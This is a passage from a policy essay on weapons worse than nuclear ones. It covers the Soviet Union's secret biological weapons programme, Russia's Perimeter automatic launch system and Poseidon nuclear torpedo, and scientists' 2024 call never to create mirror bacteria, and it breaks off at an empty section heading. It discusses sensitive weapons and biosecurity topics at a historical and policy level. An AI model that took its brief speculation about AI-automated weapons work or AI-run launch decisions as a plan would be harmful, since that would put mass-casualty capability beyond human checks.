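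There is better evidence that fear of American cheating wasn't the main reason the programme lasted. Soviet intelligence never identified a site of the supposed American programme between 1971 and 1992. The KGB nevertheless told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found these briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme was over but did not necessarily tell the officials and officers below them.

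If some leaders did know, the American renunciation may have made the weapons more attractive to them. Zilinskas argues that a weapon unknown to any other country promised a great advantage, because nobody would have prepared a defence against it. As in the arms-race trap, a Soviet planner who believed the Americans were cheating would want to build the weapon to keep up, and one who believed they had stopped would want to build it to get ahead. The treaty provided for no inspections, so neither had much reason to expect the United States to catch them.

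But the trap works only if being the only country with the weapon is an advantage. For it to be one, the Soviet Union needed some idea of how biological weapons would help it win a war that its nuclear weapons could not win, and there is little sign that it had such an idea.

### Scientists in search of money

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, was the most influential scientist behind the expansion. In the early 1970s he became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body. Soviet biology was far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov feared that genetic engineering would widen the gap. Zilinskas thinks he concluded that appealing to the military was the fastest way to get money. Former colleagues say he remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

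The remark may be apocryphal, as Zilinskas admits. The story of how Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership is also second-hand. It comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from the programme, who never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum to the Central Committee but heard about it from friends. Ovchinnikov sent the memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, reportedly modelling it on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin to build nuclear weapons.

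Still, nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most important advocate. Several said that he wanted the political power and research money that came with biological weapons and had no personal interest in the weapons themselves. In 1974 the government issued a second edict, this time to promote biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Soviet biologists therefore got support for civilian research as well as for the work that gave their country an illegal arsenal.

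### Generals in search of a mission

Ovchinnikov also needed an ally in the armed forces, and he found one in General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor decorated for evacuating about 100,000 wounded soldiers from Kharkov during the Second World War. Smirnov had run the biological programme since the 1950s and believed in it, but he had to win over the officials who thought that nuclear weapons made it redundant. Zilinskas suggests that Smirnov did so by warning that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to help generals get money for their projects, and the doubters could not independently check its claims.

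Civilian leaders were poorly placed to check them either. According to one of the General Staff's senior strategists, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev disliked thinking about war so much that he trembled during exercises when he had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He left most military decisions to the defence ministry. Zilinskas also speculates that the programme helped Brezhnev with critics of his improving relations with the United States. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" but would continue massive military programmes. An expanded biological programme would have shown the critics that he meant to continue them.

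In the early 1970s the Soviet General Staff felt insecure despite its nuclear arsenal. It thought the United States had better missiles, command systems and naval forces. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and planners worried about how many soldiers China could send across it. This sense of inferiority would have been an ordinary reason to want any additional weapon. But the biological programme kept growing even after the General Staff became more confident about both rivals in the late 1970s.

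The programme's momentum is easier to explain by who depended on it than by what it contributed to Soviet security. Leitenberg attributes its survival to a small group of senior academicians, the 15th Directorate and officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the arms industry. They had laboratories, careers and budgets to protect. A belief that the Americans were cheating could have started the expansion, but it does not explain well why the programme continued through twenty years of finding no American one.

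### Too secret to question

The biological programme was even more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Very few civilian officials or military officers had the special clearance it required. Between 1990 and 1993, researchers interviewed former Soviet planners at length about military strategy. The published results covered nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons but never mentioned biological ones. Many of the people who would normally have asked what a new weapon was for, and whether another missile would be more useful, did not know the biological programme existed.

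Koblentz argues that this is a general problem with biological weapons, because governments hide them so thoroughly that civilian leaders struggle to control their own programmes and usually misjudge those of other countries. Secrecy also removed the Soviet arsenal's deterrent value, since it could not discourage an American attack if the Americans did not know about it.

People in both Washington and Moscow argued that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. In Washington they did so during Nixon's review, which was broad and included outside scientists. The few sceptics in Moscow were inside the defence ministry and were arguing against the programme's own chief, who could cite secret intelligence they had no way to refute.

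But openness probably isn't the whole explanation. The General Advisory Committee had direct access to the top of the American government in 1949 and still lost the argument over the hydrogen bomb. The United States also had more to gain from a ban on biological weapons than the Soviet Union did. It had the stronger economy and believed it led in most military technologies, so it benefited if nobody had a cheap weapon that might offset those advantages.

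### Weapons without a plan

Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked every former weapons scientist they interviewed how the Soviet Union meant to use biological weapons. None had the clearance to know, so they could only guess from conversations with military colleagues. Many said the target was China, whose huge population worried Soviet planners. Others expected the weapons to be used in a nuclear war, when an epidemic could kill many survivors of the missiles and slow the enemy's recovery.

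The second idea comes closest to a worse-than-nuclear weapon, since it would make a nuclear war harder to recover from. But Leitenberg concludes that the biological weapons the Soviet Union had built could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. They could have hit only Europe, NATO forces around its edges, and China. If the General Staff was most concerned about a war with the United States, the Soviet Union had spent two decades preparing weapons that could not reach most of its main enemy's cities.

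A contagious disease used against China would have spread beyond it, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners would have had to avoid such diseases for fear of infecting neighbouring countries. A non-contagious weapon would have been more usable but much less catastrophic, as Martin also expects of targeted biological weapons. The Soviet government may also have worried less about its own people than the makers of a true doomsday weapon would have to, because it had vaccinated almost the whole population against smallpox, one of the contagious diseases in the programme. There is no evidence that Soviet leaders chose a weapon they expected to destroy their own country.

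Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, even question whether the Soviet military had any doctrine for using biological weapons in battle. Its plans may still be in closed archives, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove there were none. But Cross and Carus find that the scientists who promoted biological programmes in Britain, Canada, Japan, the United States and elsewhere also rarely had a clear military purpose in mind. Some of these countries looked for a purpose after their programmes had begun, much as the Pentagon did with the hydrogen bomb.

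### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military biological facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had no right to inspect the site, and Western experts argued about the cause for more than a decade.

Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger, was among those who found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 he took a team to the city, and they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military site in the days before they fell ill. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and was now president of Russia, admitted the same year that the military was responsible.

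The accident showed that the programme endangered Soviet citizens even in peacetime, but the leadership did not stop it. The current head of Ovchinnikov's old institute has said that the party and government issued further decrees in 1981 and 1985 to support the work, which he calls biosecurity, in line with Russia's official position. A government that lets the public and the press discuss such an accident would probably find it harder to continue, but the Soviet government could lie about what had happened.

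### The defectors and the admission

Western governments learned the programme's size only when people who had worked in it told them. Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and later described the programme in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). Until then, American intelligence had grossly underestimated the programme. Cross and Carus quote a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council who regarded this underestimate as the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

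In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors told the Soviet government that they knew about the programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, wrote to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, with some of the details. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) introduces the internal papers from this period, in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the cover story. In 2010 the Archive thought it unclear how much Gorbachev had known before Zaikov's letter. Leitenberg is now certain that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme while denying it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher. Politburo papers show that discussions had begun in November 1986, with a proposal to destroy the stockpiles but keep everything else.

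It is puzzling that Gorbachev did not close a programme with so little strategic value, since he had agreed to deep cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons over the defence ministry's objections. Leitenberg points out that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and that he was losing control of the country. Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. A government that has broken a treaty for years must also admit the violation or hide the evidence when it stops, which gives even a reforming leader a reason to delay.

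In 1992, under American pressure, Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention and that it had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. In September Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. Western aid helped turn many of the civilian institutes to legitimate work. The three main military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders, and under Vladimir Putin Russia again claims that all the work was defensive. In April 2025 the US government reported that Russia still had an offensive programme.

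The United States did not resume making biological weapons when it discovered the Soviet Union's huge arsenal. It relied on diplomacy, better defences and its existing nuclear weapons. This is evidence against the idea that a state must match every terrible weapon its rival acquires, though it comes from the last years of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and war seemed unlikely.

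Automated research would make such a programme even harder to discover. The Soviet Union needed tens of thousands of people for its programme, and a few of them eventually revealed it. A state whose AI systems did most of the laboratory work could share the secret with far fewer people. Any of them might still defect, but they would be much easier to watch.

### How rare such programmes are

Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century. The number running offensive programmes at the same time peaked in the late 1970s at no more than ten. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff, didn't last long and never produced an effective weapon. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have been able to spread disease on a large scale.

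These counts are uncertain because governments hide biological programmes well. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) gives the example of Libya, which Western governments had long suspected of having a biological programme. American and British experts who investigated after 2003 found that it did not exist. The underestimate of the Soviet programme was the opposite error, and it was far more consequential.

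If about two dozen of the world's nearly 200 countries have had a programme, the rate is roughly one in eight. But most countries could never take part in a great-power war, and the rate is much higher among those that could. Cross and Carus list four large offensive military programmes since the Second World War, in the Soviet Union (and later Russia), the United States, China and North Korea. By their account, all three of today's strongest powers have had one. Only the American programme ended in a public renunciation with the records open to historians.

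Cross and Carus doubt that advances in biology will set off a new arms race, because states have avoided biological weapons mainly for their lack of military use, and new techniques have not changed that. Their argument fits most cases but poorly explains the Soviet expansion, since Ovchinnikov and Smirnov used a scientific advance to revive a stagnant programme. Cross and Carus call the Soviet programme anomalous, and it was unusually large. But the danger of a great-power war with such weapons depends on the exceptions, and this one involved one of the two Cold War superpowers.

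The record of use is more reassuring. Japan, which spread disease in China during the Second World War, is the only country known to have used biological weapons on a large scale. Several other great powers had biological weapons programmes during that war but did not use the weapons in any comparable way, although they were fighting for survival. Malet and Rogers repeat a claim that the Red Army deliberately caused an outbreak of disease near Stalingrad in 1942, but other researchers blame the wartime collapse of public health.

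The Soviet Union fought no great-power war after 1972, so nobody knows what its leaders, if they had been losing one, would have done with the biological weapons developed in those years.

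## Russia's automatic launch system and nuclear torpedo

American officials could dismiss Kahn's doomsday machine because they trusted their ordinary nuclear forces, or at least thought they could repair them. Leaders in Moscow have often been less confident. During the Cold War they feared that American missiles would kill them before they could order retaliation, so their engineers built Perimeter, a system for sending the order after they were dead. More recently Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would reach the American coast underneath any missile defences. Both grew out of the belief that an enemy might soon be able to attack and escape retaliation, and the AI scenario depends on the same belief.

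### Twelve minutes to decide

Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, said in a 1992 interview that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he had firmly believed the United States was able and willing to strike first. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) published the interview in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon.

Korobushin also described how little time the leaders would have had. Satellites could spot incoming missiles about 30 minutes before they landed, but commanders waited for radar to confirm the attack, which left about 14 minutes. Sending the launch order to every site took 13 seconds, and their own missiles needed another 60 seconds to get ready. The leaders would therefore have had a little over twelve minutes to decide, and much less if the attack came from a submarine near the coast.

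Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter in 1974, nine years before President Reagan announced his "Star Wars" plan to shoot down missiles from space. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* links the two, but Star Wars didn't start the project, though it may have made Soviet leaders more anxious. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, the journalist David Hoffman's summary of his history of the period, describes their fear of "decapitation", meaning that they would be killed before they could respond to an attack.

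*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Pavel Podvig's book on Russia's arsenal, gives three conditions for retaliating without a fresh order from the leader:

- The leader has authorised it in advance, probably early in the crisis.
- Equipment confirms that commanders have lost contact with the leader.
- Sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.

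A command centre could then launch Perimeter's rockets, which carried radio transmitters. The rockets would broadcast the launch order over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, and missiles in silos could fire even if their crews were dead.

The danger would come in a crisis, after the leader had given the authorisation, because a single accidental explosion that also destroyed a communications centre could then meet the other two conditions. A radar fault could not meet these conditions, because nothing would have exploded. A nuclear accident in an ordinary week could not meet them either, because nobody would have given the authorisation.

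### Who would have fired the missiles?

The best-known accounts disagree about whether people or machines would have made the last decision. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, revealed the system to the public in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), an article for The New York Times. He wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated". Hoffman calls the system only "partially automatic". In an article for West Hawaii Today (2012), he describes a few duty officers in a deeply buried concrete sphere who might have had to decide whether to launch.

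Both men relied on the same witness, Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications specialist who was assigned in 1984 to perfect the troubled system. It went on combat duty the next year. Yarynich cautiously shared key details with Blair in the early 1990s and later talked to Hoffman, whose 2012 article was Yarynich's obituary. So the two accounts probably differ less about the equipment than about how much freedom the officers had. According to Daily Kos (2009), the officers had to check whether the system was switched on, whether they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and whether there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they were "empowered" to launch. If their orders also required them to launch, they could have prevented a launch only by disobeying.

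The Soviet officials contradict each other more directly. Korobushin told his American interviewer that "there was no need for anyone to push a button", although the system stayed off except in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a leading missile research institute, told the same interviewer that his team had designed an automatic trigger and two senior officials had approved it. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected the design, and it "was never realized". Hines and colleagues record that Akhromeev did so on Korobushin's advice, so if Surikov was right, Korobushin had described as real a system he had helped to stop.

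Surikov's version is more convincing. Both interviews are available only as summaries made from notes, so a misunderstanding is possible, but the chapter in Podvig's book also reports that planners considered an automatic version and rejected it. Once switched on, that version would have fired unless someone stopped it within a set time, and the planners worried that they might be unable to. By all indications, the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter only in a form that needed a human order.

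The Soviet command was badly frightened and had a design for a fully automatic system, but it still kept people in charge. This is some of the best evidence against the 60-Second War's assumption that frightened governments would give up control. However, Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, cautions that keeping a human in the loop is not a complete safeguard. Officers in a buried sphere would have had to rely entirely on their instruments because they could not look outside.

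US presidents addressed the same problem by giving some generals and admirals advance authority to launch nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington during an attack. Blair (2014) explains that this was unthinkable in a political system as centralised as the Soviet one, so the Soviets dug deep bunkers and built Perimeter instead. A ruler who fears a coup may similarly prefer software to a general with launch codes. AI would make that choice more tempting because it could handle judgements that the Soviet designers had to leave to officers.

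### A reason to wait, and a reason to tell

Perimeter's defenders say that it made nuclear war less likely. Without it, a leader who saw a warning of attack had to fire within minutes or risk never firing. Perimeter let the leader switch it on and wait, because the country would retaliate against a real attack even if the leader was dead. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and nobody would launch. Yarynich made this argument, and Blair told ABC News that the system relieved pressure by giving the Soviets some confidence that they could launch "even if they didn't make a fast decision".

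The argument is sound only if the leaders trusted the system. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet officials did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack well enough to respond effectively. He thought the Soviet Union therefore planned to strike first in a crisis. Korobushin denied this and said the plan was to launch after detecting an attack but before it landed. Neither man described leaders who were content to wait for the explosions before launching. Perimeter may have reassured them a little, but no Soviet leader ever had to rely on it for the country's survival.

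The Soviet government kept its deterrent secret. Yarynich called this "utter stupidity", because a retaliatory system can deter only an enemy who knows about it. In November 1984, American intelligence watched the Soviets exercise the system when they fired two missiles 40 minutes apart, but at the time it looked like an ordinary test.

Secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant mainly to reassure the Soviet leaders, because a back-up can calm a leader who fears a decapitating strike even if the enemy has never heard of it. Secrecy also made it harder for the Americans to plan attacks on the system's bunkers and rockets. But it meant the system could not discourage a decapitating strike, which was a serious drawback because the system would otherwise matter only after millions of people had died.

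Russia no longer keeps Perimeter's existence secret. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system still worked, and in 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it during an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump replied by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines.

Perimeter isn't a doomsday weapon as defined here, because it adds nothing to the destruction Russia's missiles could already cause. The version with officers in the bunker was a reasonable hedge for a government that expected to have only minutes to react. The automatic version would have been much closer to Kahn's machine, particularly because no one could have controlled it.

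### The torpedo that everyone heard about

Russia revealed Poseidon, a huge nuclear torpedo, long before it was ready. In November 2015, a state television report on a meeting of generals showed a page of plans for the weapon, apparently by mistake. In *Dr. Strangelove is back*, Tegmark (2015) called the leak "hardly accidental".

In March 2018 Putin officially presented the torpedo along with several other weapons he called invincible, including Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine and, supposedly, almost unlimited range. Putin said Russia had developed them because the United States had withdrawn in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences and ignored Russian objections. Interceptors are designed to hit ballistic missiles, which follow a high, predictable path. A torpedo avoids interceptors completely, and a cruise missile that flies low for thousands of miles can approach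 from a direction nobody is watching.

ifeng's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026) traces the giant nuclear torpedo to the 1950s, when planners saw it as an alternative to missiles for delivering heavy warheads. Missile defence later gave Russia a new reason to build one, much as genetic engineering had revived the stagnant Soviet biological programme.

Putin announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon within a few days of each other in October 2025. Russia's chief of staff said that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres, and Putin told officials to begin preparing for its deployment. TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) described the torpedo test as part of a pattern of Kremlin nuclear signalling. Putin claimed only that Poseidon's reactor had started and propelled it "for a certain period of time", not that it had travelled anything like the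 distance across an ocean.

In *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, Nilsen (2026) reports that the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon, began sea trials in August 2026. Work on it started in July 2014, and the navy was supposed to receive it in 2020. Russia plans three submarines of this class and has started building the second. An older submarine, the *Belgorod*, has carried the torpedo for tests.

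Headlines sometimes overstate the programme's progress. In May, Aris (2026) published an article titled *Russia deploys Poseidon nuclear torpedoes and Satan II ICBMs*, but in July Putin was still describing combat duty as a goal, according to Sputnik's *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026). At the end of October, a Russian naval association said that the submarine *Khabarovsk* would join the fleet soon. Experts cited by ifeng thought delivery might take another year or two, and guessed that the first torpedoes would go on patrol before 2030.

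### How bad would it be?

Nobody outside the Russian government knows how powerful Poseidon's warhead is. Early reports put it at up to 100 megatons, twice the Tsar Bomba, but later Russian reports said 2 megatons. If each of the three planned submarines carries six torpedoes, as Nilsen reports for the *Khabarovsk*, the fleet would have 18. By DuBridge's two-thirds rule, a 100-megaton bomb destroys about 100 times the area that a 100-kiloton warhead does, so 18 would destroy as much area as about 1,800 100-kiloton warheads. At 2 megatons each, they would match only about 130. The modelled nuclear war that kills more than 5 billion people uses 4,400 of these 100-kiloton warheads.

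The rule also overestimates the torpedo's blast damage, because it describes explosions in air, whereas water would absorb much of the blast. Supporters and alarmed critics instead both talk about a giant wave. Fourlis (2026), in *«Όπλο της Αποκάλυψης»*, cites Western military analysts who think each torpedo could cause a radioactive tsunami and leave large coastal cities uninhabitable for decades. The Russian analyst Dmitry Boltenkov told the newspaper Izvestia that Poseidon would send a tsunami over everything on an enemy's coast.

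The wave is the weaker part of this claim. An earthquake can lift the sea along hundreds of kilometres, but a bomb pushes water outwards from one point, so its waves lose height quickly as they spread. A torpedo that exploded in a harbour would destroy the city around it, much as an ordinary nuclear warhead would.

The contamination is more believable. In 1946 the United States exploded a nuclear bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll, and the spray left the target ships so radioactive that the navy cancelled the next test in the series. The plans shown on Russian television described making coastal areas unusable for a long time. Tegmark thought they described a cobalt bomb, which could spread the damage much further. But he was interpreting a glimpse of a document, and no public evidence since then shows that Russia has built such a warhead.

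Without the cobalt, Poseidon is a slow, dirty way to destroy ports that Russia's missiles can already destroy. It would make an all-out war somewhat worse, but it would not be worse than nuclear war. It also poses no special danger to Russia, which is an ocean away from the targets. The name "doomsday weapon" exaggerates its likely effects, and an expert quoted by Nilsen's newspaper, The Barents Observer, called it primarily a psychological weapon.

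Poseidon seems too expensive to be only a bargaining counter. Russia could have stopped at speeches and a prototype if it just wanted something to trade away, but it is building a class of submarines and a Pacific base for them. Still, Russia might accept limits on Poseidon in exchange for limits on American missile defences. The last treaty on the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, so these limits would need a new agreement.

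### An arms race against a shield that doesn't work yet

Poseidon makes sense as a hedge only if American defences might one day stop Russia's missiles. The system that the United States built after leaving the missile-defence treaty in 2002 could not stop them. It consisted of 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, intended for a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Each interceptor can destroy at most one warhead, and Russia has well over a thousand long-range warheads. In Denník Štandard's *The US anti-missile system would not intercept a single Russian nuclear warhead*, the physicist Ted Postol, who has criticised missile defence for decades, expects the system to fail completely against Russia.

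Russian planners fear what the system could become, especially combined with a first strike. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that Russia has 1,500 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of them, leaving 150. If a shield then stops 90 per cent of those, 15 still arrive, which is surely enough to deter any American president. If it stops 99 per cent, Russia can expect only one or two to arrive, and a single surviving submarine with six torpedoes would matter more than all the missiles. The torpedoes are therefore nearly worthless as a hedge against a mediocre shield but very valuable against an excellent one.

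A government has to act on forecasts before it knows which it will face, and cautious planners act on the worst one. The *Khabarovsk* was launched more than eleven years after construction began. If Russia had waited for proof that its missiles no longer got through before starting work, the country would have been defenceless for a decade.

The United States once did the same. In the 1960s American intelligence worried that the Soviet Union was building a nationwide missile defence. Partly to overwhelm it, the Pentagon developed missiles that each carried several warheads. The suspected network turned out to be designed to shoot down aircraft, but the Americans deployed the new missiles anyway, and the Soviets copied them. In 1972 both governments agreed to limit missile defences because they recognised that such defences encourage the other side to build more weapons.

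Earlier American governments told Moscow that their missile defenses were meant only for small arsenals. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a shield against attacks by any enemy, including major powers, and later named it Golden Dome. The order came too late to explain a submarine that Russia began in 2014, but it makes Russia's old fear of American missile defense look less paranoid. It also makes Russia less likely to give up Poseidon, since an interceptor in space cannot hit a torpedo. Military experts cited in *Isplovila je ‘podmornica sudnjeg dana‘* (Perković, 2026) think that defending against Poseidon would be futile in practice.

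Russia still had cheaper ways to prepare for better missile defenses. It could have built more missiles, fitted them with decoys or put more of them on trucks. The decision to build Poseidon therefore looks like an exaggerated response to a legitimate worry, one that leaders could have made without losing touch with reality. Designers promoting an old idea and a president who liked frightening weapons seem to have contributed.

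### What fears about AI could add

Fear of AI would be harder to correct than fear of missile defence. Outsiders can count interceptors and watch tests of them, but they can't see a program that finds submarines in sonar recordings, and the navy that owns it has good reason to keep it secret. Sanchez's finding that submarine detection is improving only slowly might not reassure a nervous government, since Russia began building the submarine meant to carry Poseidon when American missile defences could hardly threaten its arsenal.

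Faster research could reduce the pressure to build weapons early. If an automated shipyard could produce a new torpedo in one year, a government could wait for better evidence that it needed one. But if the enemy could also deploy a new shield within a year, the government would have gained nothing. It would feel safe waiting only if it could build a countermeasure faster than its enemy could build the threat.

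Fears about submarine detection and missile defence would also reinforce each other. Perimeter is useful only if some missiles survive to receive its order. Poseidon can avoid missile defences by travelling underwater, but the submarine carrying it must survive long enough to launch it. If leaders believed that AI could find their submarines and intercept their missiles, neither system would reassure them much. They might leave torpedoes waiting on the seabed, which Boltenkov thinks Poseidon can do, or let computers launch missiles at the first warning.

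A government that doubts its deterrent is more likely to turn first to systems like these than to an engineered disease. Both times Moscow had such doubts, it looked for a new way to order or deliver nuclear attacks and kept the warheads it already understood. A government would probably have to lose faith in every such workaround before it saw a disease as a better deterrent. By then it would also fear losing its remaining missiles, and might fire them before the disease was ready.

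## Mirror bacteria and the call not to build them

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world never to create mirror bacteria, organisms that don't exist and that nobody yet knows how to make. They feared that such bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the planet. Some of them had spent years working towards making mirror bacteria, unlike Szilard, who described the cobalt bomb before anyone could build one but had no such project of his own to give up. Mirror bacteria are the clearest present-day candidate if a government ever wanted a biological doomsday weapon.

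### Life with its handedness reversed

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life almost always uses only one of the two. The amino acids that make up its proteins are left-handed, for example, and the sugars in its DNA are right-handed. A mirror organism would consist entirely of the opposite forms. It could only be made in a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

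On its own, a mirror bacterium would behave like its ordinary counterpart. The danger comes from how other living things would respond to it. Molecules in the body bind to partners whose shapes fit theirs, and a reversed molecule no longer fits. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala compared these molecules to gloves, saying "My left glove won't fit my right hand," in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

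The immunologist Timothy Hand became worried about mirror bacteria when he looked at the steps that come before antibodies. He had not been worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. But the cells that first detect an invader use receptors that depend on handedness, so mirror bacteria might never trigger an immune response. Ordinary bacteria often get through the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying.

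Plants and animals could have the same problem. The viruses and other natural enemies that limit ordinary bacteria would probably also fail against mirror bacteria, which could then spread like an invasive species. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), doctors would have only a few usable antibiotics and no vaccine. Researchers could probably develop new treatments for people, with great difficulty, but they likely could not protect every threatened species.

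In the worst case, mirror bacteria would be worse than nuclear weapons mainly because they would be permanent. The soot from burning cities eventually falls out of the sky and survivors can farm again, but mirror bacteria established in the soil would keep evolving and infecting crops.

### How the would-be builders changed their minds

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) traces the warning back to a February 2019 meeting in Virginia, where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists gathered to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation. They chose to propose making mirror bacteria, which they hoped could produce longer-lasting drugs. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. The foundation awarded two grants totaling nearly $4 million, according to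 the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Chinese and European agencies also funded work on mirror biology.

Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Few people noticed, because the technology was remote. By 2019 the technology was much closer, but the chemists making mirror molecules and the biologists building cells knew little about each other's progress. Glass doesn't remember any immunologists or infectious disease specialists at the Virginia meeting.

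Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began studying the danger with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he explained his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman found no mistake, and neither did the experts he consulted. Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak then worked with a group of researchers who tried and failed to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 funding, came to believe the danger was real, and so did Glass.

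*Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, appeared in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries, including the United States and China but not Russia. Two of them wrote in *Think Global Health* that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Most of the group had been sceptical at first. They admitted that their analysis was uncertain but could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

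They judged that the ability to make mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major advances. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that researchers expected it to take ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. In November 2026, Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* still put it at ten to 30 years. Because the range had not shrunk after two years, it is better read as a rough indication of difficulty than as a predicted date.

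The group recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed they were not extraordinarily dangerous. Built-in safeguards would not be enough, because someone else could remove them. The group asked funders not to support such work, and governments to consider controls on the most important precursors. It wanted no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which have medical uses.

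### Many statements and no ban

The scientists briefed the White House, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments before they published, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reports that nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June 2025, many of whom thought self-regulation was not enough. Others met in Manchester in September. The National Academies also held a workshop that year at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the scientists had founded.

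International bodies took up the warning unusually quickly. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for steps such as a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could cross them. According to SBS's *'Existential threat'*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited mirror life as one reason for setting the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

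Funders had more direct power. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American philanthropies announced that they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, while Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that those who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Adamala has said that virtually everyone in the small field agreed not to. But this restraint is voluntary, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not yet imposed a moratorium.

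Scientists disagree mainly about how early to stop. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the reversed version of the cell's protein factories. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop them because they might make useful medicines more efficiently, and he thinks a molecular tool is far from a living organism. A ban on the finished organism alone would hardly hold back medicine, but it might leave a violator with little work left to do. An earlier line would give others more time to notice a violation but would block some useful research. At a Geneva panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, the adviser Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines rather than broad global frameworks.

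### Scientists who think the danger overstated

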